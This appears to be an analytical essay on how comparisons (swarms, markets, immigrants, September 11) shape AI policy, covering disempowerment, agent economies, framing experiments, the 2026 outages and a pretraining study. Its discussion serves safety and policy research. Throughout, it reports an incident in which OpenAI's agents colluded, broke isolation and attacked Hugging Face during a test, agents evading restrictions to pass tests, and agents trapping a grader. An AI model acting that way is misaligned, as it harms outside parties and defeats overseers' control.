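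A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*, thinks the problem would disappear if AI systems were corrigible, meaning that they let people correct them. This would help the people with the right to correct them, but a factory's neighbours would gain nothing from an AI system that only the factory's owner could correct.

Gradual change also leaves time to respond, possibly with help from AI. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He argues that their account includes only feedback that makes matters worse and leaves out how people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. He expects the anticipation of very advanced AI to cause major upheaval, which he calls a social singularity, before the AI arrives.

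Resistance seems likely, but it may fail, and the conflict could do great harm. People's means of resisting also weaken over time. A strike, for example, works only while employers need workers. Anyone who plans to respond later should at least protect those means now.

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy and of major company decisions. They also suggest taxing income from AI, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and giving people AI delegates to represent their interests. They accept that limits on AI will mostly delay the process, because companies and countries that ignore them will gain an advantage. They think nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it.

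### Technologies rather than agents

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, March 2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that markets and bureaucracies are the right comparison for AI in general. They see a large model as a new way for people to use what others have learned, as writing, printing and libraries were, and not primarily as an intelligent agent.

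The comparison is based on how training condenses a vast amount of human writing and images into a form that people can use. A market price similarly sums up what many buyers and sellers know, and a bureaucracy's files reduce people to a few categories. These summaries leave out a great deal but let huge numbers of strangers coordinate. On this view, asking when models will become smarter than people distracts from more useful questions, such as whose knowledge the summary omits and who profits from it.

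The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which took decades to change nearly everything. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners had redesigned them around electric motors, almost 40 years after the first power stations. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise both optimists and pessimists for treating AI as a separate species.

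Comparisons between species rank minds by intelligence, but Narayanan and Kapoor think the ability to change the world matters more. People get most of that ability from technology, including AI, and can decide how much of it to give to AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to trust AI with important work only after it has proved reliable at less important work. They recommend familiar controls, such as audits, monitoring, limited permissions and automatic cut-offs.

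Both works appeared more than a year before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and parts of the attack match their descriptions well. OpenAI's training had encouraged the agents to work together, and better isolation and a stronger response to early warnings might have prevented the attack. *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer and Suhendra, 2026) also denies that AI systems are rebelling but accepts that they pose risks.

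Other parts of the attack are harder to explain without treating the systems as agents. Libraries, for example, do not recruit other libraries to break into a company. Markets and bureaucracies do develop arrangements that nobody designed, such as informal rules among officials, as Farrell and his colleagues could point out. But this weakens their case against speaking of agents, because a corporation is a social technology too, and people sensibly speak of its aims and hold it legally responsible, even though it consists of employees and paperwork.

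Slow adoption would not have helped either, because the attack came from an unreleased model during a test, before customers had any chance to be cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for controls still holds, but their expectation that AI will earn trust step by step does not cover a developer that gives an untested model tools and removes its safeguards. Their account is more convincing about how fast AI will change hospitals and law firms than about what may happen inside an AI company.

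### Rules for the places where agents meet

If the danger comes from how AI systems interact, making each one safe will not be enough. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that a group of AI agents with different skills may reach general human-level ability before any single agent does. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis. A developer who tested the agents one by one could miss the group's ability.

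Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose that agents trade with one another in virtual economies that are partly or completely sealed off from the human one. Market rules would govern the trades, while reputations, auditable records, and human oversight would help limit collective dangers. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) sorts such economies by whether someone designed them and how easily their effects can spread outside. By default, agents will join the existing economy without special rules. In high-risk industries, governments might instead require developers to test agents in a sealed economy first.

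A sealed economy protects people only if it stays sealed, and OpenAI's attempt to isolate its agents failed in July. Reputation records would have to follow the owner, because otherwise an owner could replace an agent that has a bad record with a fresh copy that has none. Even with these weaknesses, investigators would learn much more from an official marketplace with good records than from an improvised message board.

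Bariach and Law (2026) use a story in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* to explain why good agents may not stay good. A hundred fishing boats hear a warning that there are whales ahead. Ninety turn back, and the ten that continue return with fish. Next time, fewer boats may turn back. AI agents that respect human values could similarly lose business to agents that do not. They use the term "unruly swarms" for populations whose behaviour nobody could predict by aligning each agent separately.

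A fine can deter boats from fishing near whales. If a catch is worth $10,000 and inspectors identify one offender in five, any fine above $50,000 makes fishing there unprofitable on average. A fine would mean little to an AI agent that is trying to pass a test and will stop running tomorrow, so it has to fall on the owner, who can then choose or train agents differently. Inspectors would also need to trace each agent to its owner.

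Bariach and Law compare agents without shared rules to people in what the philosopher Thomas Hobbes called the state of nature, where nobody can rely on anyone else's restraint. In 1651, Hobbes proposed that people give up some freedom to a ruler strong enough to enforce peace. For AI agents, that power would belong to whoever controls the servers, payments and login details they need. But many rival companies and governments control these things, and an agent's owner who dislikes one provider's rules can move to another. The providers would first have to agree on common rules, with no ruler above them to enforce the agreement.

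## How the choice of comparison affects judgement and policy

A writer who compares AI agents to people without a ruler will probably recommend an authority to govern them, while one who compares them to bees in a hive may want to split them up. Such comparisons may change what people conclude, or they may only express what people already believe. Psychologists have tried to find out which, mostly through experiments on topics other than AI.

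### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiments are by Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky, in *Metaphors We Think With* (2011). Participants read a short report about rising crime in an invented city and said how the city should respond. In one experiment, half read that crime was a beast ravaging the city, and the other half read that it was a virus. Of those who read "beast", 71 per cent wanted tougher enforcement, such as more police, compared with 54 per cent of those who read "virus". The rest mostly favoured social reform.

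A 17-point gap is large for a change of one word, and it exceeded the difference between Republican and Democratic participants. But most readers of each version still chose enforcement. Few participants thought the metaphor had influenced them, and most pointed to the crime statistics, which were the same in both versions. The metaphor had no effect when it came at the end of the report, which suggests that it works by changing how people interpret what they read next.

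Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers repeated the test in four experiments in 2014. They added a version without any metaphor, and in two of the experiments they also asked for people's opinions before they read the report. They found no difference between the beast and virus versions. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whatever the wording. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public opinion on crime had shifted since their first studies. They updated their materials and found the effect again in two new experiments. The effect therefore seems to exist under some conditions, but is less dependable than the first results suggested.

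### Metaphors for AI

In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), Pranav Khadpe and colleagues tested how metaphors for an AI system affect people's opinions of it. In their main study, 260 people used what they believed was an AI assistant, though a hidden person gave the answers. The researchers compared the assistant either to something unskilled, such as a toddler, or to something highly skilled. People who had expected less skill rated the assistant more highly afterwards. In a separate study, however, people were more eager to try a system that sounded competent, so a metaphor that attracts users can also lead to disappointment once they use the system.

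Ziv Epstein and colleagues (2020) found that describing an art-making AI as an agent instead of a tool changed how participants divided credit and responsibility among the people involved. This is closer to a policy question, because a law on AI also has to settle who is responsible. But neither experiment measured opinions about what governments should do. Researchers could test this directly by giving people the same account of the July attack, changing only the term for the agents (a swarm, a foreign country or faulty software), and asking which laws they wanted. They could also ask people's opinions of whatever the agents were compared to, since the objection to Harari's talk of AI immigrants was partly that it might harden opinions about human immigrants.

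*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of the public's own metaphors for AI. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the researchers asked nearly 13,000 Americans to complete the phrase "AI is like" and sorted most of the usable answers into 20 groups. The most common comparisons were with a tool (10 per cent), a brain (10 per cent) and a search engine (9 per cent). None of the 20 groups was a swarm, an army or a foreign country. Those comparisons come mainly from people who write about AI, although the survey ended before large populations of agents were in the news.

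Cheng and colleagues tested how well the metaphors predicted people's trust in AI. Age, gender, ethnicity, survey date and AI use explained 12 per cent of the differences in trust. Adding the metaphors, and how warm, competent and human-like they made AI seem, raised this to 21 per cent. People who called AI a thief tended to trust it less, but the survey cannot show that the metaphor caused the distrust, because people who already distrust AI may be more likely to call it a thief.

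Matthijs Maas, a legal researcher, lists 55 comparisons in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* and argues that they affect policy at every stage, from which inventions get funded to how judges apply old laws. In lawsuits over AI image generators, for example, artists called the models collage tools that store compressed copies of their pictures. Defenders replied that a model is more like an art inspector who measures pictures without keeping them. If the first description is right, copying is much easier to prove. Maas also warns that treating AI as a product leads to product-safety rules, which may miss dangers that arise during development. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, for example, happened during development.

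Comparisons used as arguments can be wrong, although Maas thinks a metaphor is never strictly wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. For example, the collage comparison fails if an image model does not in fact store copies of its training pictures. His examples are also better evidence that comparisons accompany policies than that they cause them, since lawyers and campaigners choose the comparison that suits their case.

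### What is left when the comparison is removed

One way to judge a proposal is to delete the comparison and see whether the reasons for the measure survive.

Tom Davenport, who co-wrote a book on AI agents, wants governments to ban large swarms of them. In *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026), he compares agents to bees and to teenagers who gather in flash mobs. He also makes an argument about supervision that does not depend on these comparisons. He thinks people can keep track of only a small group of agents, "perhaps fewer than ten", and he does not trust agents to monitor one another.

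Supervising many agents is difficult, but the limit of ten is a guess. The number a person can supervise depends on what the agents can do. The project on mouse brain cells used several thousand agents that each answered one narrow question, and a limit of ten would have prevented it. The same limit might not have prevented the July attack, because OpenAI had started each agent to work alone. A law would have to cover all agents that can reach one another, whether or not their developer meant them to form a group. Davenport notes that police respond to flash mobs and that agents have no police, so the comparison with teenagers supports creating police for agents more than it supports a ban.

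Crawley and Tanaka recommend population pacing, which means gradually increasing the number of agents in controlled conditions while measuring how their hacking ability changes. Developers would use the results to estimate the critical population size, above which Crawley and Tanaka's model predicts growth, and keep the population below it. They would repeat this for each new AI model, because a better one can lower the critical size enough for a shrinking population to start growing.

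They also propose ecological red teaming. Red teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. In this version, testers would look for ways a population of agents could increase its own numbers. They would measure how many new agents a successful attempt could support and how quickly defenders shut down unauthorised ones.

Crawley and Tanaka drew this idea from animal populations, but the case for it does not depend on agents resembling animals. Developers can measure whether larger groups hack better, and if they do not, the predicted threshold does not exist. Tanaka's experiments with names showed that 800 agents can behave differently from 8. The main problem is that the tests are expensive and could be dangerous, as OpenAI's hacking test was in July. Pacing would require much better isolation than OpenAI had.

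Tristan Harris, president of the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns on the harms of technology, told NBC that signs of AI acting on its own should be taken as seriously as the intelligence warnings before September 11, 2001. The Indian Express (2026) reports that he also supported the AI companies' plan to bring in outside evaluators and cited people inside the industry who want to slow development. His listeners, like the national security adviser in Amodei's analogy, have to decide how to act on incomplete information.

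The comparison fits one part of the July attack well. Before September 11, different US agencies had pieces of information that nobody put together. At OpenAI, staff saw the agents' message boards in May and June, but the leaders responsible did not understand what they meant. Both failures support better reporting within companies and to governments. However, the 2001 warnings are now known to have been right, while an official who receives a new warning does not know whether it is. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly because of intelligence about weapons that turned out not to exist.

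Because OpenAI had misjudged its own agents, outside evaluators would be a reasonable response to the July incident even without the comparison to September 11. Slowing development would need a further argument that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, which the comparison does not provide. The comparison also draws attention to people who plan to kill, whereas the July agents were trying to pass a test.

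Military language can mislead in a similar way. War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* discusses "kamikaze watchers", agents that set traps to observe a grader even though this might end their own runs. The word "kamikaze" suggests devotion to a cause, although the article warns against attributing loyalty to the agents. It recommends that defence organisations act before swarms enter chains of command. The agents' speed and the failure to contain them are enough to support that recommendation.

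A different comparison can also change the recommended remedy. Hobbes's state of nature suggests a single ruler for AI agents. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects several large platforms, each controlling its own agents, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. He prefers the example of markets, where different institutions hold different powers. His test is whether a person harmed by the combined actions of many agents can reach someone with the authority to put the harm right. This test is useful for any system of rules, including those that don't resemble a market.

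Writers who describe AI in opposite ways sometimes reach similar conclusions. Davenport describes agents as dangerous swarms and Newport describes them as ordinary programs that prompt a language model in a loop, but both object to companies letting agents run without human supervision. Neither description is needed to reach that conclusion, so it is probably based on evidence of what unsupervised agents have done.

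### The outages of November 2026

Microsoft's services failed on November 12, 2026. The next day, a communications failure led the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs American air traffic control, to halt departures nationwide for nearly five hours. On November 16, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase's online banking also had problems. That day the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Fox News that a contact of his suspected superintelligence was responsible.

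According to The New Republic's *Markwayne Mullin's Strategy for FAA Mess Is to Push Wild Theories*, the contact suggested that AI programs that write and repair their own code work too fast for older systems, so each repair causes more problems. Mullin said this "kind of makes sense to me" but gave no evidence.

Investigators found a more ordinary explanation for the FAA's failure. Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026), which draws partly on Reuters, reports that the contractor L3Harris had installed a router in Arkansas. The transportation secretary said the installation produced about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds and overloaded the network. This disrupted 17 of the FAA's 22 centres that direct long-distance flights. The following month L3Harris said that two types of router had been incompatible and that a recent cable upgrade had worsened the problem, according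 to The Daily Beast's *New Theory Emerges After Flight Disaster Goon's Outage Chaos*. JPMorgan and Microsoft attributed their own failures to separate technical causes.

The word "superintelligence" made the contact's theory sound more dramatic than it was. The Trump administration uses the term for AI in general, and the contact had described clumsy automation, not a hostile swarm. The claim also became stronger as it spread. Mullin found the idea plausible, but Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026) presented AI as the likely cause.

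It was reasonable to ask whether AI software had contributed to the failure, because three days earlier the FAA had introduced SMART, an $875 million AI system that helps staff find and fix problems in air traffic. Officials denied that SMART was involved, and investigators can test this by checking which equipment it was connected to. They can do little to test the claim that superintelligence was responsible, because it does not identify a program or a machine.

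Unrelated failures sometimes come close together, though Mullin also said he did not always believe in coincidences. If the United States had 50 large outages a year, spread at random, the chance that at least one of the year's 73 five-day periods contained four or more would be about one in three. Nobody knows whether Mullin's contact would have suspected AI without months of warnings about rogue agents, so the case is only suggestive evidence that the warnings affected judgement.

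### Whether text about hostile AI makes models hostile

Descriptions of AI may also affect AI models, which learn from human writing. If much of that writing portrays AI as deceitful, a model might learn to associate AI with deceit and act deceitfully itself. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training four versions of a small model, varying only the text about AI in the training data.

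The researchers trained one version on ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most material about AI, along with stories of evil machines. They trained the other two on ordinary text with about 1 per cent artificial documents added. These documents showed AI systems in difficult situations, behaving badly in one version's set and well in the other's. The models then answered 4,174 questions by choosing between a good and a bad action. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, but not the other 1,503. The table shows how often each version chose the bad action.

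| Training text | Situations covered by the added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI material removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Adding text about bad AI had a small effect that did not extend to new situations. The resulting score of 51 per cent is also about what a model would get by choosing at random. Adding text about good AI had a much larger effect, which did extend to new situations.

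Developers normally train a model further to make it helpful and safe. After this stage, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary version still chose the bad action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the version trained on text about good AI. The version trained on text about bad AI also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that clear examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to train away. But when they added text about bad AI only near the end of the initial training, the harm remained after the further training.

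The models had 6.9 billion weights, far fewer than leading models, and the researchers could afford only one training run of each version. Choosing between two written answers is also much simpler than acting as an agent. The later training left out the kind of reinforcement learning that companies now use, which rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI found that such rewards had encouraged its agents to get around restrictions, so the study does little to explain the July attack.

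Newport cites the study as evidence that models talk about AI running amok because they were trained on science fiction. The experiment does not isolate the effect of fiction, because the filter also removed news and technical writing about AI. The experiment also measured the models' choices, not how they talk.

The results also give writers little reason to stop warning about hostile AI. A developer concerned about the effect can add better examples to its own training data. Tice and colleagues found that adding them only in the last 1 per cent of initial training brought most of the benefit and lowered scores on tests of general ability by about two points on average.
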